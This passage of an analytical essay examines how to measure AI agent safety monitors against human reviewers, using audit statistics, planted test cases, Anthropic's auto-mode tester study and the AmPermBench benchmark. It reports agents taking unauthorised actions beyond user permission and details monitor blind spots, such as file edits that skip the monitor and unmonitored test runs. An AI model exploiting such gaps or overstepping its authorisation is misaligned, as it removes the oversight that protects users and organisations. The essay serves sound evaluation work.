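When the labellers disagree, a more experienced person decides. Luo and Gao use a cheaper version of this arrangement, in which the monitor replaces one labeller. The monitor and a first human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the monitor's reasoning. The best annotators check a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. Luo and Gao don't assume that either side of a dispute was right, so it may lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline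 or a better monitor.

This makes sense for running a service, because the strongest reviewers spend their time on disputed cases. An experiment that compares the monitor with people would need two changes. The stronger reviewer reads the monitor's argument but only a label from the person, which favours the monitor, so either both should give unsigned reasons in the same format or the reviewer should see neither. Agreement also makes a label final, so any error that both make is recorded as correct. The stronger reviewer should therefore also receive a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

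A reference can also lose its independence over time. Late in Luo and Gao's reporting period, the human reviewers' labels began to match the audit on every measure. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit no longer measured the reviewers' accuracy, and they advise against reporting any human score from that point on. That seems right, because reviewers who had been making many mistakes are unlikely to have suddenly become perfect, and an auditor who had begun to confirm whatever label was already there would produce the same record.

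### Damage that appears later

Some harm only shows up after the session, such as when a colleague has to restore deleted branches from a backup or a stranger uses a leaked password. Users' complaints can also reveal harm. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI has reasoning models study users' responses to find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. This kind of evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the monitor's or the human reviewer's verdict. But a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that an output was harmless. Luo and Gao cite evidence from another product that explicit feedback can be rare and can come mostly from a small group of users.

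Blocked actions have no outcome, so if experimenters label harm from outcomes alone, a monitor that correctly stops a disastrous command will appear to have blocked something harmless. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a version of this problem, that safeguards which block actions limit what the company can learn about how its models would behave without them. Labellers have to judge what the blocked command would have done, and they can often find out by running it on a copy of the project.

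Knowing the outcome also affects people's judgement. A labeller who hears that a deletion cost a team two days of work will probably find the command more reckless than one who doesn't. Labellers can therefore record one verdict based on what was knowable at the time and another once the outcome is known. The first is fairer to a reviewer who had to decide on the spot, while the second is closer to what the organisation cares about. Either verdict can support a comparison only if the follow-up period is the same length for the monitor's cases and the human reviewer's.

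### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers often show that the monitor agrees with people instead of establishing reference labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts rate a conveniently available set of cases, the developers check how often a model gives the same ratings, and if agreement passes some threshold, they then rely on the model alone. Average agreement can hide wide variation between the qualities being rated. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues of 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

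When harm is rare, high agreement is also easy to reach, because two reviewers who allow everything will agree on every case while catching no harmful outputs. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can even fall as reviewers' labels improve, because reviewers who stop marking nearly everything as negative start to find real positives, and they sometimes disagree about those.

Luo and Gao score the monitors and people against audited labels instead, using the net detection rate, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Their monitors had been in production for more than a year, and the measures of each component looked acceptable. But in the first audit of the whole system, the monitors scored −0.022 at detecting failures that were the agent's own fault, no better than chance. People working alongside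 them had been compensating for the monitors' poor detection. By the last reported audit, the score had risen to 0.550, against 0.611 for the human comparison. For failures caused by information the business had never supplied, the monitors scored 0.686 and the human comparison 0.553.

The net detection rate counts a percentage point of false positives as heavily as a percentage point of sensitivity, which is a weakness when harm is rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 outputs are harmful. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.80, and one with 75% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate scores 0.745. The first catches 180 harmful outputs and raises about 9,980 false alarms, while the second catches 150 and raises about 500. Many organisations would prefer the second, so experimenters should report sensitivity and the false positive rate alongside any combined score.

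### Harm among the outputs that nobody flagged

Safety reviewers mostly read flagged cases, so an organisation learns a lot about its monitor's false alarms and very little about its misses. The resulting error is called verification bias, and it arises whenever people check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. Labellers check all 1,000 and find that 200 are harmful. They also check a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs and find 2 more. If the experimenters count only the harmful outputs the labellers found, the monitor caught 200 of 202, and its sensitivity appears to be 99%. But the labellers checked only one in 99 of the unflagged outputs, so each of the 2 represents an estimated 99 harmful outputs. The monitor therefore missed an estimated 198, and its estimated sensitivity is 200 ÷ 398, or about 50%.

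That estimate rests on two cases, so it is very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful outputs among the unflagged runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%. It uses the binomial distribution because normal approximations fail with such small counts. The number missed could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 713, and the sensitivity anywhere from 89% down to 22%. Even if the audit had found no harmful outputs in 1,000, the interval for the number missed would still reach about 365, which would mean a sensitivity as low as 35%.

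The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as the audit grows. If the labellers read 10,000 unflagged outputs and found 20 harmful ones, the estimate would stay at about 50% and the interval would narrow to between about 40% and 62%.

Labelling mistakes matter most in this part of the audit. If one of the 2 harmful labels was wrong, the estimated sensitivity rises from 50% to 67%. If the labellers overlooked a third harmful output, it falls to 40%. Every harmful label among the unflagged outputs therefore deserves a check by a different labeller, as do some of the harmless labels.

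Verification bias barely affects the false positive rate. The monitor flagged 800 harmless outputs, which is about 0.8% of all harmless outputs whether it missed 2 harmful ones or 198. A developer who checks only flagged outputs can therefore report an accurate false positive rate alongside a sensitivity that is far too high.

### Auditing four groups

In paired shadow running, outputs fall into four groups according to who flagged them. Labellers can check a different share of each group, as long as they choose at random within it. Each harmful output they find is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if they read one in 50 outputs from a group, each harmful output they find there counts as 50. The table continues the hypothetical example, with a human reviewer who flagged 500 outputs.

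| Flagged by | Outputs | Audited | Weight | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 200 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Monitor only | 800 | 400 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Human reviewer only | 300 | 150 | 2 | 24 | 48 |
| Neither | 98,700 | 1,974 | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,724 | | 187 | 398 |

With the weights, the monitor's sensitivity is 200 ÷ 398, or about 50%, and the human reviewer's is 168 ÷ 398, or about 42%. Without the weights, the monitor would appear to have caught 160 of 187 harmful outputs (86%) and the human reviewer 144 (77%). The two agree on 98.9% of all outputs, even though each misses about half or more of the harmful ones.

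The estimate of 150 in the "neither" row comes from three cases, and its exact interval runs from about 31 to about 440. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere between about 29% and 72%, and the human reviewer's between about 25% and 60%. The two can still be compared even though these ranges overlap almost completely, because both sensitivities are divided by the same unknown total of harmful outputs. The monitor caught an estimated 200 harmful outputs and the human reviewer 168, so the ratio of their sensitivities is 1.19 however many both missed. The uncertainty about that ratio comes only from the sampling of outputs that at least one of them flagged.

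When the monitor and the human reviewers check the same outputs, an organisation can find out which catches more harmful ones by auditing only the outputs that at least one of them flagged. To learn whether the better of the two is good enough, it also has to audit the outputs that neither flagged. In a randomised comparison, where each output goes to only one of them, auditing the flagged outputs isn't enough to compare them, because each misses an unknown number of harmful outputs in its own share.

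The weights are correct only if the outputs that labellers read are chosen at random. If labellers pick unflagged outputs that look suspicious, they will find more harmful outputs per hour, but nobody can tell how many other outputs each harmful one represents.

### Estimating misses from the overlap

Capture–recapture estimation seems to offer a way to avoid the audit of unflagged outputs. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With a monitor and a human reviewer in place of the two catches, the estimate is

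total harmful = (caught by monitor × caught by human reviewer) ÷ caught by both.

In the example, this gives 200 × 168 ÷ 120 = 280 harmful outputs. The two caught 248 between them, so both would have missed only 32, whereas the audit's estimate was 150.

The formula assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch a harmful output that the human reviewer caught than one the reviewer missed. That is rarely true, because some harmful outputs are easier for both to spot. Suppose that 200 harmful outputs are blatant and 100 are subtle, and that the monitor and the reviewer each catch 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones, without influencing each other. Each catches 190, including 163 that both catch. The formula then gives an estimate of about 221 harmful outputs in total, with only about 4 missed by both. They actually missed 83, nearly all of them subtle.

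Monitors and human reviewers who read the same transcript can also both miss harm that it doesn't show. If an agent runs a script that deletes files, and neither the script's contents nor the deletion appears in the transcript, both will probably let it through. Such cases can't be detected from the overlap between the outputs that monitors and reviewers flag.

The formula can also give too high a total. If the monitor is good at spotting leaked passwords and people are good at spotting misunderstood requests, they will catch few of the same cases, and the formula will overestimate how many there are. Adding a third reviewer lets analysts estimate how much what one reviewer catches depends on what another catches, but adding reviewers won't reveal harm that all of them are bad at seeing. Capture–recapture is therefore best used as a warning. If it estimates many misses, there are probably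 at least that many, unless the monitor and people specialise in different kinds of harm.

### A model rates everything and people rate a sample

In the randomised comparison of defaults proposed earlier, a model would do most of the grading and people would check a sample. Kim sets out a two-stage design that uses the people's grades to correct the model's mistakes. In the first stage a model rates every output. In the second, people rate a subsample that the experimenters draw with probabilities they have chosen themselves. For the share of harmful outputs, Kim's estimator comes to

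estimate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [ mᵢ + (δᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

where N is the number of outputs, mᵢ is the prediction for output i from the model's rating, yᵢ is the human rating, πᵢ is the probability that the experimenters select the output for human rating, and δᵢ is 1 if they selected it and 0 if they did not. Every output contributes the model's prediction. An output that a person has rated also contributes the model's error, scaled up to represent the outputs that no person has seen.

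Suppose a model rates 1,000 outputs and calls 100 of them harmful, and people rate a random 100 of the 1,000. The people find harm in 6 outputs that the model called harmless, and no harm in 2 that it called harmful, so the model undercounted by 4 in the sample. Each sampled output represents 10 outputs, so the corrected total is 100 + 40 = 140, or 14% instead of the model's 10%.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Experimenters set the probabilities and so know them exactly. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. Experimenters can even use the verdicts of the monitor they are testing as the first-stage ratings.

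Kim also works out how many human ratings such a study needs. Let n* be the number it would need without a model, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. The required number of human ratings is then

n = N ÷ [1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − R²)].

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, a study needs 65 human ratings if the model rates 2,000 outputs and about 92 if it rates 400. Each additional model rating reduces the number of human ratings needed (n) by less than the one before, and n never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

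People can also rate a larger share of the kinds of output for which the model is a poor guide. In one of Kim's examples, the R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The most efficient design has people rate 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if they rated the same share of each. The largest saving in Kim's examples is 12.9%.

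Model ratings save less human work when harm is rare. In the example with four groups, the monitor's flags predict harm with an R² of only about 0.10, because most flagged outputs are harmless and half of the harmful ones are not flagged. If every output is sampled for human review at the same rate, even unlimited model ratings would save only 10% of the human work.

Sampling flagged outputs more heavily reduces the number of readings much more. Kim's formula for two groups assumes that ratings vary equally in both, but here they vary more among flagged outputs, 20% of which are harmful, than among unflagged ones, only 0.2% of which are. Under the standard rule for dividing a sample between groups, people would read flagged outputs at about nine times the rate of unflagged ones, which would cut the number of readings by roughly 40%. More than 90% of those readings would still be of unflagged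 outputs.

Kim's design treats human ratings as the truth and, as Kim acknowledges, doesn't account for unreliable raters. When human reviewers are themselves being evaluated, their verdicts can't serve as the second-stage ratings, which must instead be reference labels from people outside the comparison. The sample size also depends on a value of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates the model's performance, the experimenters will collect too few human ratings, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

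### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

In March 2026 OpenAI published what looks like a comparison of a monitor with people in live use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had found other incidents that might have been missed. The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

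The claim gives the monitor's sensitivity on misbehaviour that employees noticed and chose to report. Those are likely to be the blatant cases, which a monitor should find easiest. OpenAI found no cases in the "human only" group, so the capture–recapture formula would put the number missed by both the monitor and the employees at zero, even if they shared a blind spot and had overlooked hundreds of incidents.

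The number of reports also matters, but IT Brief UK does not give it. If employees reported 10 incidents and the monitor flagged all 10, its true sensitivity on incidents of that kind could be as low as 69%. If it flagged 100 out of 100, the lower bound would be 96%.

The employees were using the agents for their own work, not acting as human reviewers, and nobody had asked them to check tens of millions of sessions. The monitor found more than they did, which shows that it is useful but not that it does better than people whose job is to review sessions. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real, open-ended traffic, which is the main limitation.

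The claim covered less of OpenAI's activity than a reader might assume. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had not applied its earlier monitoring to all training and other runs in which models used tools. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*, the attack on Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity tests where the misbehaviour monitors were not active. A monitor can flag everything that employees report from ordinary coding work and still miss the start of the year's most serious incident because it isn't running there.

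OpenAI's later tests also began with known incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes replaying a small set of tasks on which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI did not give the number of cases, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way the second time. In October, OpenAI reported that its expanded monitoring had detected the Hugging Face attack in a simulation. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this reconstruction has been published. Replaying incidents is a reasonable way to check that a known gap has closed, but it can't show how many incidents remain undiscovered.

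One part of the October system does address verification bias. Its first layer screens the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, and Diario TI explains that OpenAI is still assessing whether this screen detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the screen for further review. Each case found in this sample would represent 20, so OpenAI can estimate how much the screen misses. But the next reviewer is also a model, so the estimate leaves out anything that both overlook. Internal Codex traffic goes straight to the second layer, so the sample doesn't show what monitoring misses in that traffic.

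OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes evaluating the monitors with audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors. By November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Wider coverage closes the gap that the July attack came through, but the monitor's sensitivity within the covered traffic remains unmeasured. A random audit with independent human labels could measure it, but would require a lot of reading. If the monitor had missed 1,000 incidents in 20 million sessions, one session in 20,000 would contain a miss, and people would have to read about 60,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one. Experimenters can reduce that number by sampling more heavily from sessions that a second, more sensitive model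 flags as suspicious, as long as all remaining sessions keep a known chance of selection. They can also plant cases that they already know to be harmful or harmless.

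## Testing detection with planted cases

A planted case is a harmless item made to look harmful, which experimenters insert into ordinary work to test whether monitors and reviewers catch it. They know the right answer because they wrote the item, and they don't have to read tens of thousands of sessions to find one. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 82% to 95%, whereas the audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs in the earlier example left a range of 22% to 89%. However, the result applies to real harm only as far as the planted cases resemble real ones.

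### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have long used planted cases, through a technology called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the software removes it and the screener checks the image again.

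Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more of the planted images also found more of the real items, and the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the score. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Scores on planted cases can therefore help rank people or show a change over time, but they may overstate the share of real threats those people would catch.

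Scoring individuals takes many items. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, the rest being luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it grows:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

where r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ the reliability with k times as many items. Doubling the 100 images would raise it from 0.7 to about 0.82. Airport screeners see enough bags for this, with an average of 345 planted images each per half-year. A user of a coding agent who answers 100 prompts a week, one of them planted, would need nearly two years to reach 100 items. Experiments with such users can measure them as a group but can hardly score individuals.

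Detection of the planted images rose over the four years, and the screeners' scores bunched near the top. As a result, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year.

Developers can cause a similar effect by adjusting a monitor until it catches a familiar set of items. Apollo Research guarded against this when it tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared one set of attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

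### People miss more when harm is rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, used planted cases to test whether radiologists miss cancers because cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancers and 50 without, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Each planted case went to one radiologist. About 0.3% of the ordinary mammograms showed cancer, and adding the planted ones raised the overall share to about 1%. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the share with cancer was 50%.

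The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven in the laboratory, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to someone who expected to see them. The false positive rate was somewhat lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though chance could explain the difference.

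The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so cannot explain the extra misses there. But people can also look harder when they know they are being tested, which may explain part of the gap. A cleaner design was hardly possible, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at the clinic's rate would have required thousands of normal images.

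*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on visual search, reports the same pattern. People become more cautious about reporting a target when it appears in, say, 2% of images instead of 50%. They catch fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. If a monitor judges each case separately, earlier cases can't influence its judgments, so rarity shouldn't affect it in this way. A test set in which half the cases are harmful will therefore tend to make people look better against such a monitor than they would if harm were rare.

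Planting cases makes harm less rare, which can change the behaviour being measured. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials, each containing a T and followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a second experiment with two target letters, the gain for each letter depended on how often the extra trials contained it. Heavily planting one kind of dangerous command could likewise make users look harder for that kind than they normally would.

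*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists making threats less rare and giving screeners feedback among the purposes of planting threat images in airport X-ray scans, along with measuring performance. An experiment that compares a monitor with people as they ordinarily work has to limit both the increase in frequency and the feedback.

### Planting a case in an agent's work

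Experimenters first choose a harm that both the monitor and the human reviewer are supposed to prevent, such as the loss of colleagues' work, and write an item around it. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy up branches on a laptop, and a prompt appears for a command that would delete a colleague's branch on the shared server. Before anyone judges the item, people outside the comparison confirm that it is harmful under the written standard.

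A planted item has to fit the project, with plausible names and believable steps leading up to it. Each harmful item also needs a harmless counterpart, such as the same deletion in a session where the user and the colleague both agreed to it. Without these, a reviewer who blocks everything would get a perfect score. Airports that project only threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags have this problem, and Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms. Evans and colleagues avoided it by planting 50 normal mammograms. The items should also vary in difficulty, since items that everyone catches can't show who is better.

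Next, the experimenters randomly choose in advance which sessions will contain a planted item and where in each session it will appear. The items can be rarer if more people take part. If 0.2% of ordinary prompts concern harmful actions, planting one harmful item per 100 prompts raises the total to about 1.2%, six times the normal rate. Planting one per 500 only doubles the normal rate, but then 1,000 planted cases require 500,000 prompts.

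Software can make a planted item harmless by changing only the command text that the user sees, so that approving the prompt runs the innocent command underneath. A dedicated safety reviewer can receive a staged transcript that never enters the official record. When a reviewer catches a planted item, someone has to step in before the reviewer shuts down a service or calls a colleague at night. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was planted when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

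Reviewers should know that the organisation plants cases, but not when. The radiologists had consented to the study in advance, and none of them reported recognising a planted case. Threats projected into luggage images are easier to recognise as planted. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. If a screener reacts to a flaw in the image, that doesn't show they would have detected a real weapon.

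The experimenters record each verdict, its time, the reviewer's reason, and how many cases the reviewer had already judged. They record the reason because a user may reject a dangerous command without noticing the danger, for example when they wanted the agent to do something else first. Similarly, radiologists in the mammogram study had to mark where they saw a lesion. The monitor has to judge the same command as the reviewer, with the same session history.

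The experimenters debrief participants only after everyone has finished, because people who have heard about the planted items will look for them. They explain what they planted, assure anyone who approved an item that nothing was damaged, and ask participants whether the items looked staged. They can also ask users whether they would really have allowed the action, since sometimes only the user knows.

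### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment followed much of this procedure. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers and the monitor judged the same commands, unlike in Anthropic's comparison of flagged production sessions.

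The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. These figures are enough to calculate the full table of tester and auto mode decisions.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
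| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Only the 806 commands on which they disagreed affect the difference between them. With b = 800, c = 6 and n = 1,053,

difference = (b − c) ÷ n = 794 ÷ 1,053 = 75.4 percentage points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = about 1.37 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is about ±2.7 points (1.96 times the standard error), or 72.7 to 78.1. The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the selection of testers.

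The table is also relevant to whether people should check the commands that the monitor lets through. Together, auto mode and the testers blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. Testers like these would have stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, while the monitor would have stopped 88% of the commands that the testers let through.

The testers' rate of blocking dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Airport screening, where the same people meet many planted cases, offers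 some support for a real decline. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate for projected threats fell by 2% after ten minutes of high workload and then declined faster as the shift went on.

### What the 75-point gap leaves open

The ±2.7-point interval treats the 1,053 commands as independent tests of the monitor, but Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. Suppose, for illustration, that there were nine, that each went to 117 testers, and that auto mode always blocked eight of the commands and never blocked the ninth. It would then have blocked 936 commands, one fewer than it actually blocked. The exact confidence interval for eight out of nine runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. The monitor would still have done far better than these testers, but the 89% would be a much less precise estimate of how often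 it would block other dangerous commands.

Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands. This is sensible for testing attention, since a tester who approves one has probably not read it. But it reveals little about cases where the command looks ordinary and the question is whether the user allowed it. Anthropic does not say who wrote the commands or whether its developers had already adjusted the monitor to catch similar ones.

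The results include no harmless counterparts to the planted cases, so the experiment gives no false positive rate for auto mode or the testers. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% on employees' real tool calls suggests that it was not blocking everything. But that figure comes from other cases and an earlier version, and there is no matching figure for the testers. An experiment that included alarming but authorised commands would show whether auto mode can tell them from harmful ones better than people can.

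It is also unclear whether auto mode judged the commands live or in a later replay. The software changed only the text that testers saw, so the agent had not requested the dangerous command, which makes a replay more likely. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, seems to have read the results that way. The day after Anthropic announced them, he wrote that auto mode "would have blocked" 89% of the actions. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

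A replay can fairly test a single verdict if the monitor sees what it would have seen live, but how experimenters present a case can matter a great deal. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for AI agents, found that auto mode's verdicts changed with how the researchers introduced the test action. The researchers also could not score actions that the agent never attempted, so they judged auto mode on fewer cases than the other defences. Anthropic could remove the doubt about presentation by publishing what the monitor received for each planted command.

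The testers worked in a study environment. Each encountered only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't distinguish a tester who is always careless from one whose attention lapsed once, or show whether encountering one makes people more careful with the next.

### What a 97% approval rate means

The 97% approval rate in ordinary use doesn't by itself establish that many users are clicking by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they are. If 0.2% of prompts concern harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would reject only those and approve the other 99.8%.

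The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for their approval, which is a better clue because it shows that they push back when they are reading. But a plan contains many more choices that a user might want to change than a command to run the tests does.

The approval rate also excludes actions that run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

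Testers rejected 13.6% of the clearly dangerous prompts planted among ordinary ones, while users reject 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts about as often as users do, they were only a little more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one. After 50 prompts, the rates would be 5% for dangerous commands and 3% for safe ones, which is almost no sign that people were telling them apart. The testers' own rejection rate for ordinary prompts would settle this, and the vendor could presumably have recorded it.

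### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

The 81% miss rate for auto mode (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which Ji, Li and colleagues published in April 2026, four months before Anthropic's experiment. They used AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts that asked an agent to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out leftover files. The prompts made clear what the user wanted but varied in how precisely they identified the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised.

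Coverage explains part of the result, since 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that auto mode allowed without running the monitor. The outcomes for these edits and for the actions the monitor judged can be calculated from the paper's rates.

| | Unauthorised: caught | Unauthorised: missed | Authorised: blocked | Authorised: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the monitor judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
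| File edits it did not judge | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The account on besthub.dev counts all 93 file edits as misses, but 42 of them were authorised, so at most 51 can have been misses. The lack of coverage of file edits explains only part of the monitor's 81% miss rate, because the monitor also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did judge (70.3%). If it had judged the file edits too and caught every unauthorised one, it would still have missed 45% of all unauthorised actions.

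More seriously, the first row shows that auto mode blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it judged and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so its verdicts on these cases had no visible connection with whether the user had given permission. The number of cases is small, and the data would still fit a modest ability to tell the two apart. But a false positive rate of 31.9% rules out mere leniency as the explanation.

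Most of the gap between the 11% missed in Anthropic's experiment and the 70% missed here probably comes from the choice of cases. A clearly dangerous command can be recognised from its text, but the commands in AmPermBench were routine and were wrong only because they affected something the user had not meant to include. Most of the misses by Anthropic's monitor were also mistakes about consent, which supports this explanation.

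The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The consultancy OwnYourAI breaks the results down by task in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*, and its totals match those in the paper. It gives a miss rate of 53% for cancelling jobs and 93% for clearing out leftover files, which accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions. Weighting the four tasks equally would give an overall miss rate of about 75%.

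The reference labels are also open to dispute in ambiguous cases. According to OwnYourAI, a language model labelled the actions and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. Even if every disagreement were a labelling error that counted against the monitor, its miss rate among the actions it judged would still be above half. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind of overreach, reports 97% agreement between its automated judge and a person. In the disagreement it describes, the judge treated information in the context as permission, while the person read the user's request more narrowly. The paper proposes using several human annotators, which would at least show how often people disagree with each other.

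Anthropic's earlier 17% and this 81% come from different sets of cases, which later citations can obscure. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) gives the 17% and then the 81% from "further external testing", so a reader could easily mistake the second for a correction of the first.

To predict a miss rate in live use, an organisation needs to know how often each kind of case occurs. If 90% of its harmful actions were as plain as those in Anthropic's experiment and 10% were as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, a monitor with these two miss rates would miss about 17%. With an even split, it would miss about 41%. These figures leave out actions that the monitor never checks, and they combine results from different versions of auto mode. The exemption for file edits seems to have still applied after the version that Ji and colleagues tested.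 *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which ran a later release in October, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working directory still skip the monitor.

AmPermBench had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Users might have done better because they knew what they had meant, or they might have clicked "approve" as most of the 1,053 testers did. Planting ambiguous items and harmless counterparts in users' own sessions would test this directly.

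### Checking without finding

Measuring how much people do when they review, such as how long they spend or how many tests they run, is a risky substitute for planting cases. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In the study, 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

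Of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a usable result, participants did some extra checking in 65 but corrected the defect in only 28. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of these they didn't realize what it meant.

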